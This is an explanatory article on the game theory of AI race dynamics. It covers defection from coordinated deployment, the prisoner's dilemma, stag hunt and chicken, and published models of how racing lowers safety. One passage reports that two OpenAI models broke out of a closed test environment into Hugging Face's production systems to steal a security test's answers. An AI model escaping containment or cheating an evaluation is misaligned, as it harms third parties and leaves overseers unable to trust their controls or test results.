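# Defection from coordinated AI deployment and the multipolar outcomes it could produce

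## What coordinated deployment, defection and multipolarity mean

Coordinated deployment is an agreement or shared understanding among developers of artificial intelligence (AI), or among states, about when and under what safeguards they train, use or release powerful systems. Keeping to such an agreement slows an actor down, and an actor that slows down while its rivals do not may lose customers, investors or military standing. Defection means gaining speed by openly or secretly departing from restraints that others still observe. Game theorists, economists and scholars of international relations study why actors defect, how others respond, and whether one actor or several hold power afterwards.

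In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that society might need to buy time. Yet each company and country, they wrote, is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and nobody has the technical and political tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

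The signers of the statement were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said they wanted the option of slowing down but no pause for now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented under the statement that going slower would help, but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

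The leading labs could in theory slow their models at any time, but their proposals depend on mutual collaboration and some regulation (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Each lab holds back because of what it expects the others to do in the meantime. Goodwill alone has not solved this problem. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace on 12 September 2026, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), but in early December Amodei was still setting out what that would require (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

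### Who could agree, and on what

Companies are the most obvious parties to coordinated deployment, but they seldom act alone. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes races strictly between companies, races between companies backed by states, and races directly between states. A government can push its companies forward because it fears a foreign rival, or hold them back. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls.

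Groups that use openly released models are harder to bring into any agreement. The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify a copy. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US labs and policymakers fear that such models, many of them Chinese, are closing the gap and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. Publishers can stop releasing new models but cannot recall existing copies. The people who hold those copies are too many and too scattered to negotiate with, so an agreement would have to reach them mostly through the publishers.

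The parties could restrain training, which determines what systems exist, or public release, which determines who outside the company can use them. They could also restrain internal use, when a company uses a model for its own coding and research without selling access to it. Deployment includes both public release and internal use, and it matters a great deal whether an agreement covers both. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. A company in that position could keep every promise about release dates and still speed up its AI development, because its unreleased models help build their successors. If this went far enough, it would become recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

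A model can also cause harm before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a security test. One of the two was, according to Nolan, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pact about public launches would not have covered it.

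### Leaving, cheating and staying outside

Suppose several developers have agreed to hold back and one rival is moving faster. The others face much the same pressure however this came about, but the remedy depends on the cause.

The rival may have withdrawn openly. The others then know it has left and can respond at once, by speeding up themselves or by imposing whatever penalty the agreement provides. Preventing open withdrawal requires making it unprofitable in advance, and a quick, predictable response from the others helps to do that.

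A developer can also defect in secret, by training or using systems it has promised not to while appearing to comply. Others then respond late or never. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up or pause at any moment. When a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so a longer delay makes defection more tempting. If anything, the model understates the temptation, because it assumes that hidden capabilities bring neither profit nor danger until they are revealed, whereas a real company can use a hidden AI system to do research. Secrecy also does damage when nobody is cheating, since an honest developer that cannot check on its rivals may speed up on suspicion alone. The remedy is verification through inspection, reporting, measurement of computing use, or anything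 else that shortens the delay.

A rival that never joined an agreement has not, strictly speaking, defected, because it has broken no promise. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Better inspection does little about an outsider because it would only confirm that the outsider is racing. Those who hold back have to offer it terms it prefers to staying out, limit its access to things it needs, such as advanced chips, or keep a lead large enough to allow some delay.

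"Defection" is used here as a neutral term for breaking an agreed restraint. Whether a defection does harm depends on what the restraint was protecting. When producers agree to restrict output to keep prices high, the public benefits if one of them breaks the agreement. Some critics of the 2026 proposals similarly suspect that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect the profits of the firms already ahead. An actor may also defect because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is about to.

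### Best replies and three classic games

Game theory can be used to analyze whether restraint can last. An actor's best reply is the choice that gives it the best outcome, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which every actor is making its best reply, so none can gain by changing its choice alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and the same situation can have more than one. Three simple games, each with two players who can cooperate or not, show how much the results can vary.

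The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two arrested accomplices, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives a more everyday example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer Rose's red one, while Rose would prefer his. Each must decide separately whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's at 2, and both together at 3. If Rose hands hers over, Bill ends with 3 by keeping his and 2 by giving it up. If Rose keeps hers, he ends with 1 by keeping his and nothing by giving it up. Bill therefore does better by keeping his cap in either case, and so does Rose. They both keep their caps and end with 1 each, when a swap would have given them 2 each. Trust does not solve the problem, because Bill would do better by keeping his cap even if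 he were certain that Rose would hand hers over.

In the stag hunt, cooperation depends almost entirely on trust. The philosopher Brian Skyrms traces the game to Rousseau, who described hunters who can catch a deer only if all stay at their posts, while each is tempted to chase a passing hare. David Hume's example is two men in a boat with one oar each. Both must row to get anywhere, and a man who rows alone tires himself out for nothing. Each man does best by rowing if the other rows and resting if the other rests, so both rowing and both resting are equilibria, though the men are better off when both row.

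Even so, a sensible person may refuse to cooperate. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigns a value of 4 to a share of the deer, 3 to a hare, and 0 to hunting deer alone. Hunting deer is then the better choice only if the partner is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. At even odds it is worth 2 on average, against a certain 3 for the hare. Cooperation gets harder as the group grows. If six partners must all stay, and each is independently 95 percent likely to do so, the chance that all six stay is about 74 percent, which makes the hare the better choice. Hume saw the same difficulty when he observed that a thousand people cannot agree to drain a shared meadow, though two neighbours can.

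Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. *Social Dilemmas*, an online text, gives the example of a school party that needs refreshments. Each parent would most like someone else to bring them, would next prefer to share the work, and would rather do all of it than see the party fail. A parent therefore does best to hold out if the others will do the work, and to give in if they won't. With two parents, there are two stable outcomes (leaving aside choices made at random), and in each of them one parent does all the work and the other does none. This rewards stubbornness, or a convincing show of it. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other no sensible choice but to swerve, but if both drivers do this, they crash.

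| Game | Best reply if the other cooperates | Best reply if the other does not | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Do not cooperate | Do not cooperate | Neither cooperates |
| Stag hunt | Cooperate | Do not cooperate | Both cooperate, or neither does |
| Chicken | Do not cooperate | Cooperate | One cooperates and the other does not |

Journalists and some strategists describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer slowing together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well, since a player who cooperates alone loses in that game too. The two games differ in whether a lab would still want to race if it were sure that all the others were holding back. It would in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt, so a lab's fear of slowing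 alone is not enough to tell which game the labs are in.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) distinguish the two motives, calling the loss from cooperating alone "exposure" and the gain from not returning others' cooperation "advantage". Bill and Rose face both, while the men in the boat face only exposure, which assurance is enough to remove. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helps to make the possible need for coordination common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it and knows that the others know it. Common knowledge could change what people do in a stag hunt, but it changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma unless the payoffs change too.

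Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and rejects it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches each game to a different situation: capability races are prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices is a stag hunt, and brinkmanship is chicken. Small changes in circumstances can also turn one game into another. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2007) alters Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. He seats one behind the other, gives each a full set of oars, and makes them so tired that neither wants to row whatever the other does, although both would like to be across the lake. These changes put the men in a prisoner's dilemma.

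### One power or several

A world is unipolar when one actor holds decisive power, and multipolar when several hold power and none can dominate the rest. A world where twenty AI developers share the market would still be unipolar if one of them, or the government behind it, could overrule the others.

A race could produce a unipolar world if one competitor gained a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others. An ordinary lead, even a profitable one, falls well short of that. How much a lead matters also depends on how fast the field is moving. If capability on some scale doubles every year, a developer six months ahead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same six months amount to a factor of 64. This is one reason recursive self-improvement is so prominent in the debate. Askell and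 colleagues note that if development is extremely rapid, the gaps between companies would probably widen, and the leader could use its position to undermine the others. In 2019 they thought the case for such a sudden finish was speculative, and that the race might instead be perpetual, with companies always trying to stay ahead. The question is still open, but by 2026 a good part of the industry took the possibility of rapid development seriously enough to ask for ways to slow it down.

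Defection can produce either kind of world. In one scenario in *GT-HarmBench*, a defence minister negotiates with a rival state over drones that kill without human confirmation. If both sides accept strict limits, they keep rough military parity. If only the minister's side speeds up, it gains a decisive edge in the air. If both speed up, they spend heavily on a dangerous arms race. Parity and the arms race are both multipolar, but under parity the rivals have time and some confidence in each other, while in the arms race they are armed, hurried and suspicious. An actor that defects hopes for the edge. Whether it gets the edge or the arms race depends largely on how soon the others notice, how fast they can follow, and how large a lead it can gain before they do.

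It is also unclear whether a single dominant defector or several close rivals would be more careless with safety. Askell and colleagues observe that in a perpetual race, a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. A defector that pulled far ahead could therefore take precautions that close rivals would skip. But no competitor would be left to force it to take them, and everyone else would depend on its judgement.

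## When racing ahead is the best choice

Suppose two rivals, either companies or states, are each building a powerful AI system. Each chooses once whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The winner gets 1, and the loser gets *L*, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher if the rival's victory would be more tolerable. If there is a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over the system, both get 0. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is *a* if both hold back, *b* if only one races, and *c* if both race. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer always wins, and rivals who make the same choice are equally likely to win.

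An actor's average payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by what it can expect from the contest.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | *a*(1 + L)/2 | *b*L |
| Race | *b* | *c*(1 + L)/2 |

### Three sets of numbers

Suppose *a* is 0.95, *b* is 0.7, *c* is 0.5 and L is 0, so that a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe. If both hold back, each gets 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. If only one races, it gets 0.7 and its rival gets nothing. If both race, each gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Racing is therefore the better choice whether the rival holds back (0.7 against 0.475) or races (0.25 against 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both race and get 0.25 when each would have got 0.475 if both had held back.

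If racing is more dangerous, with *b* at 0.4 and *c* at 0.3, mutual restraint is still worth 0.475, but a lone racer gets only 0.4. An actor that is sure its rival will hold back therefore does better by holding back too. If the rival races, holding back still brings nothing and racing brings 0.15. This is a stag hunt, and an actor should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

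If the dangers stay the same but L rises to 0.8, mutual restraint is worth 0.855 to each actor. A lone racer still gets 0.4 and its rival gets 0.32, while if both race, each gets 0.27. An actor therefore does better by holding back, whether its rival also holds back (0.855 versus 0.4) or races (0.32 versus 0.27). Even when the rival is racing, joining in would add more danger than the better chance of winning is worth.

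| | *b* = 0.7, *c* = 0.5, L = 0 | *b* = 0.4, *c* = 0.3, L = 0 | *b* = 0.4, *c* = 0.3, L = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.475 each | 0.475 each | 0.855 each |
| One races: the racer | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One races: its rival | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Both race | 0.25 each | 0.15 each | 0.27 each |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

Raising L alone can end the prisoner's dilemma above. At L = 0.5 the game becomes a stag hunt, though only just, because mutual restraint is worth 0.7125 and racing alone is worth 0.7. At L = 0.6, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does. An actor that could credibly promise to share the gains of winning would therefore weaken its rival's reason to race, even if nobody made the technology any safer.

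The game becomes Chicken when one racer is fairly safe but two are very dangerous. With *b* at 0.9, *c* at 0.2 and L at 0.5, an actor whose rival holds back does best to race, for a payoff of 0.9 rather than about 0.71. If the rival races, the actor does best to hold back, for a payoff of 0.45 rather than 0.15.

The game is crude, because real developers can be more or less careful and they interact more than once. But with it, people who argue about racing have to state the numbers they are assuming.

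### The case for racing

People who favour racing generally think that *b* is high and L is low. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the exchange. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" amounts to setting L at 0.

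A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes two fuller versions of the argument to rebut them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country months behind might be behind permanently, and that any arms control agreement would be unstable because breaking out of it would be so easy and tempting. Hunter Ash, who does not share the safety movement's fears, says nuclear deterrence depends on countries being able to own weapons without firing them. He argues that building superintelligence is the same act as firing it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that racing makes sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

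Ash's figure is about right if losing is as bad as doom. With L at 0 and *a* at 0.95, racing stops being the best reply to restraint when *b* falls below 0.475, or when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 52.5 percent. The post responds that doom is far worse than losing. In its model, a joint pause means that nobody builds superintelligence and nothing changes, while building alone is a gamble between winning and doom. By its calculation, the gamble stops being worthwhile once the risk reaches 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, or 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

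How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect that threshold, because nobody loses under a joint pause. In the game above, restraint only slows the contest and somebody still wins, so L matters a great deal. A permanent halt and a slower race are different proposals, so an argument for one may not apply to the other. The post's ratios are also open to dispute. One commenter observed that a leader might expect superintelligence built soon to greatly extend their own life, which would make the prize larger for the leader than for the country.

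### The case for restraint

The usual case for restraint is that *b* is low. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tries to derive this from an assumption behind the argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The paper argues that this would require capabilities to leap so fast that no rival could keep up or intervene. Methods of control are most likely to fail during such a leap, since there would be little time to develop new ones. Losing control would also be most dangerous with a system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces.

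They add that racing risks war, because a nuclear-armed rival that saw decisive defeat coming would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The leader could avoid this if the rival did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival thought it might win. They consider the first condition incompatible with the reasons for racing and the second unlikely. The third requires a very close race, which would leave the leader none of the extra time for safety that a lead is supposed to provide.

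They argue that even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy at home. That makes winning worth less than 1 to the country, but it may not deter a leader who expects to be one of those few.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, and, if only one races, 2 for that state and 0 for the other. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 percent confident that its rival will too, compared with the two-thirds needed in the stag hunt above. The numbers only illustrate how the outcomes rank, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would be enough.

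This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a sudden, decisive leap. If progress is gradual, *b* may well be higher, but then followers can keep up and losing is more tolerable. It is therefore hard to expect both a high *b* and a low L, though someone might if they think control will be easy even during a very fast leap. Katzke and Futerman do not rule this out, because they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

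They also show how a cautious state can end up racing. If the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous, it will build. If an agreement lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, the United States would hold back, even if it feared both outcomes as much as before.

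L is also disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. A country that still had a working deterrent after losing the race would be in a much better position than Aschenbrenner fears. Rendall et al. warn that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

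### What recent models add

Several recent papers model competition between the United States and China as a formal game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that can each keep to a baseline pace or accelerate. The first to build AGI gets a larger payoff than the second, and if either accelerates, both bear a shared penalty for the added risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain from accelerating alone exceeds that penalty.

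Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. The expected gain from accelerating alone is a quarter of the 8-point difference, or 2 points. Both countries accelerate if the shared loss is below 2, and the game becomes a stag hunt if it is above 2.

In this model, a country always wants to accelerate if its rival does, because the first country to accelerate creates all the shared danger and the second adds none. This assumption rules out cases where restraint is best whatever the rival does. The RAND paper acknowledges that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

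In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses and wins causes no catastrophe, while a state that races and wins causes one 15 percent of the time. They then ask how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to a safe victory worth 1, for pausing to be the better choice. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race, above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does, and between the two thresholds they face a stag hunt. If the winner's advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Raising L has the same effect in the simpler game.

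Their model also covers unequal rivals. In one example, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both sides acted alike. Once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4, the leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does, but the laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until the harm reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader's best response is to pause and the laggard's is to race. The leader is likely to win anyway, so racing would only add danger, while the laggard has no real chance of winning unless it races.

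Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not how governments weigh catastrophe against defeat, which the thresholds depend on. Two of them hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation. The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each adds a shared harm to a contest for a prize, and once that harm is large enough, racing against a rival that holds back is no longer the better choice. The models can show where that threshold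 lies under given assumptions, but not whether the real risks exceed it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for companies to race. Each lab wants the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the risk its speed creates. Gan models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 4 percent.

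If the contest for the prize is removed first, its removal closes more than 90 percent of that gap in risk. Its share is 65 percent averaged over both orders of removal, and 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at the assumed speed. The result therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to explain such a race, but doesn't measure how strong it is.

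### What makes restraint easier

In a 2019 paper on responsible AI development, Askell and colleagues identify five factors that favour cooperation. Each corresponds to a quantity in the two-actor game.

| Factor | Meaning | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival will probably cooperate | The probability that the rival holds back |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth a lot | A high *a*(1 + L)/2 |
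| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | A high *b*L |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival gains little | A low *b* |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is bad for everyone | A low *c*(1 + L)/2 |

The last factor may seem odd because it makes a more dangerous race easier to avoid. In the stag hunt above, lowering *c* from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts the value of mutual racing from 0.15 to 0.05. To hold back, an actor then needs only 40 percent confidence that its rival will do the same, down from 67 percent.

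Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Trust is the clearest example of a change that can solve only the stag hunt. A company that visibly trusts its rival more gives the rival reason to trust it in return, and visible distrust spreads in the same way. Where trust is not enough, the payoffs have to change. Liability and regulation do this by making a careless company pay for the harm it causes. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason that drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety.

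LaCroix and Mohseni's *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) models larger groups, in which each member can make a sacrifice to follow an ethical norm. If too few do, everyone risks losing part of what they have. Members tend to copy those who are doing better. Cooperation spreads more easily when it requires less sacrifice, when the group is small, when fewer cooperators are needed for success, and when members believe failure would be likely and damaging.

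Group size matters because one member's choice is less likely to decide the outcome in a large group. Suppose at least half the group must cooperate, each member loses on average half of what they have if the group fails, and a member who cooperates gives up 10 percent of what they have. If the others are each as likely to cooperate as not, a member of a group of 4 has a 37.5 percent chance of making the difference, so cooperating saves them about 19 percent on average, more than they give up. In a group of 20, the chance is about 18 percent and the average saving is about 9 percent, so the member does better by not cooperating.

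LaCroix and Mohseni recommend starting with small, voluntary groups and modest demands. This advice suits professional norms better than a race between superpowers, because defectors in their model avoid the burden of cooperating but gain nothing from getting ahead. When L is low, the gain from getting ahead is most of the incentive to defect.

### When the players disagree about the danger

So far both actors have had the same estimates, but suppose now that they differ. An optimist thinks *b* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.5, while a pessimist thinks they are 0.4 and 0.3. Both put L at 0. The optimist is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist is in a stag hunt and would hold back if the optimist did, but it can see that the optimist will race. It then expects 0 from holding back and 0.15 from racing, so it races too. Both would have preferred mutual restraint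 to this outcome, and each values mutual restraint at 0.475.

The pessimist holds back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will too, so it races if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the rival is an optimist. Reassuring the optimist that its rival will hold back would not stop it from racing, because it was never afraid of holding back alone. The optimist would hold back only if it changed its mind about the danger, faced a penalty for racing, or came to find its rival's victory more tolerable.

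This is a serious problem for the RAND model, which assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards. The RAND paper accepts that cooperation would depend on a shared assessment of the danger. LaCroix and Mohseni also stress that perceived risk drives behaviour, and suggest that overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them. Exaggeration could backfire, though, if an optimist noticed it and discounted the next warning.

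### Whether talk of a race creates one

A government's beliefs about its rival matter as much as its beliefs about the technology, and public talk can change its beliefs about the rival. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the language of an AI race as a risk separate from those of an actual race. A government that keeps hearing that its rival is racing will come to expect it, and in a stag hunt that expectation makes racing the best reply. The rival sees this and speeds up too, which seems to confirm what the government had heard. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

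Some of the people who say there is an AI race with China have an interest in promoting that view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies doing so in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the research behind the Transformer article, so the article and his own work are not independent sources.

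One reply is that the competition is real, whatever people call it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves conceded that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, with research groups competing for scarce talent and China announcing ambitions to lead the world in AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues expect the race to intensify as part of a wider rivalry between the United States and China. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, describing it differently will not remove the incentive to defect.

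The two sides are partly talking about different competitions. China can compete hard in chips, products and the spread of AI through its economy without trying to reach superintelligence first. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about widespread adoption than about building the most advanced models, and Rendall and colleagues write that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, an American sprint could provoke China into racing too. But China's intentions could change, and American officials might not find out until it had closed much of the gap.

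## How a close race lowers safety

In the two-actor game, each side could only race or hold back. Real developers also choose how much care to take, and more care takes more time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and several later papers build on its model.

In one model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster harms every team equally.

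A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 it does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. (The *L* of the two-actor game is the same as 1 − *e*.)

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. They thought the first condition was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build.

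### Two teams that can see each other

Suppose two teams' capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the trailing team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. Winning is then worth just under *s* − *D* to the trailing team, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.

Undercutting is therefore worthwhile whenever *s* − *D* is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader would lose the race if its safety level were above *D*/*e*, and it has no reason to go lower because it already wins at *D*/*e*. It therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D* is at least as large as *e*.

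The 2013 paper gives this formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the trailing team's choice, which is (1 − *e*) times the leader's safety level. When the lead is smaller than *e*, this makes the two scores equal, and the leader wins the tie. If the trailing team were any more careful, the leader could be more careful too and still win.

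With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, if the leader starts at complete safety, the trailing team can win by lowering its safety to just below 0.8. The leader responds by giving up a little safety, the trailing team lowers its safety again, and this continues until the trailing team has no precautions left to give up. The leader ends with a safety level of 0.2. It is certain to win, and there is an 80 percent chance that its victory is a disaster.

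With an enmity of 0.5, the undercutting stops when the leader's safety level reaches 0.4. The trailing team could win by lowering its own safety level to just below 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2, but it would get half of 0.4, also 0.2, by letting the leader win. At the leader's safety level of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity were 0.2 or lower, the leader would take every precaution.

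### Enmity, skill and the number of teams

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives an overall chance of disaster. These are the results of the 2013 formulas for a few cases:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
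| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger under all three conditions. So does a higher μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so when μ is 2, the largest possible difference in skill is worth twice that. When μ is close to 0, skill hardly matters and the teams take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues note that the technology largely determines μ, but suggest steering research towards approaches where skipping precautions gains little.

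Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this is because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

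In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, it can also make the result safer when there are few firms, because each then has enough for both speed and safety. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

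### When knowing a rival's position adds danger

In every row of the table, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cannot tell whether it is strong or weak has little idea whether taking fewer safety precautions would win it the race or only make its own victory more dangerous.

According to the abstract of the 2013 paper, the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities. The formulas only partly support this. Making capabilities public raises the danger in the third row but lowers it in the second, where enmity is lower. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the body of the paper.

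When capabilities are public, the danger comes from a close race between the two leading teams, however capable they are. When capabilities are private, the danger is that a weak team wins, which happens only if all the others are weak too. This quickly becomes unlikely as μ rises.

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. A quantity they call decisiveness sets how much more likely. A team that is 0.2 ahead on score wins 73 percent of the time when decisiveness is 5 and 88 percent when it is 10.

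In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners adds too little to a rival's chance of winning, and rivals that can see they are far apart compete less. Even above 6, the added danger may be small. For the same enmity and μ, the 2013 formulas, which describe a race with no luck, give a 49 percent chance of disaster whether information is public or private.

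They also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care.

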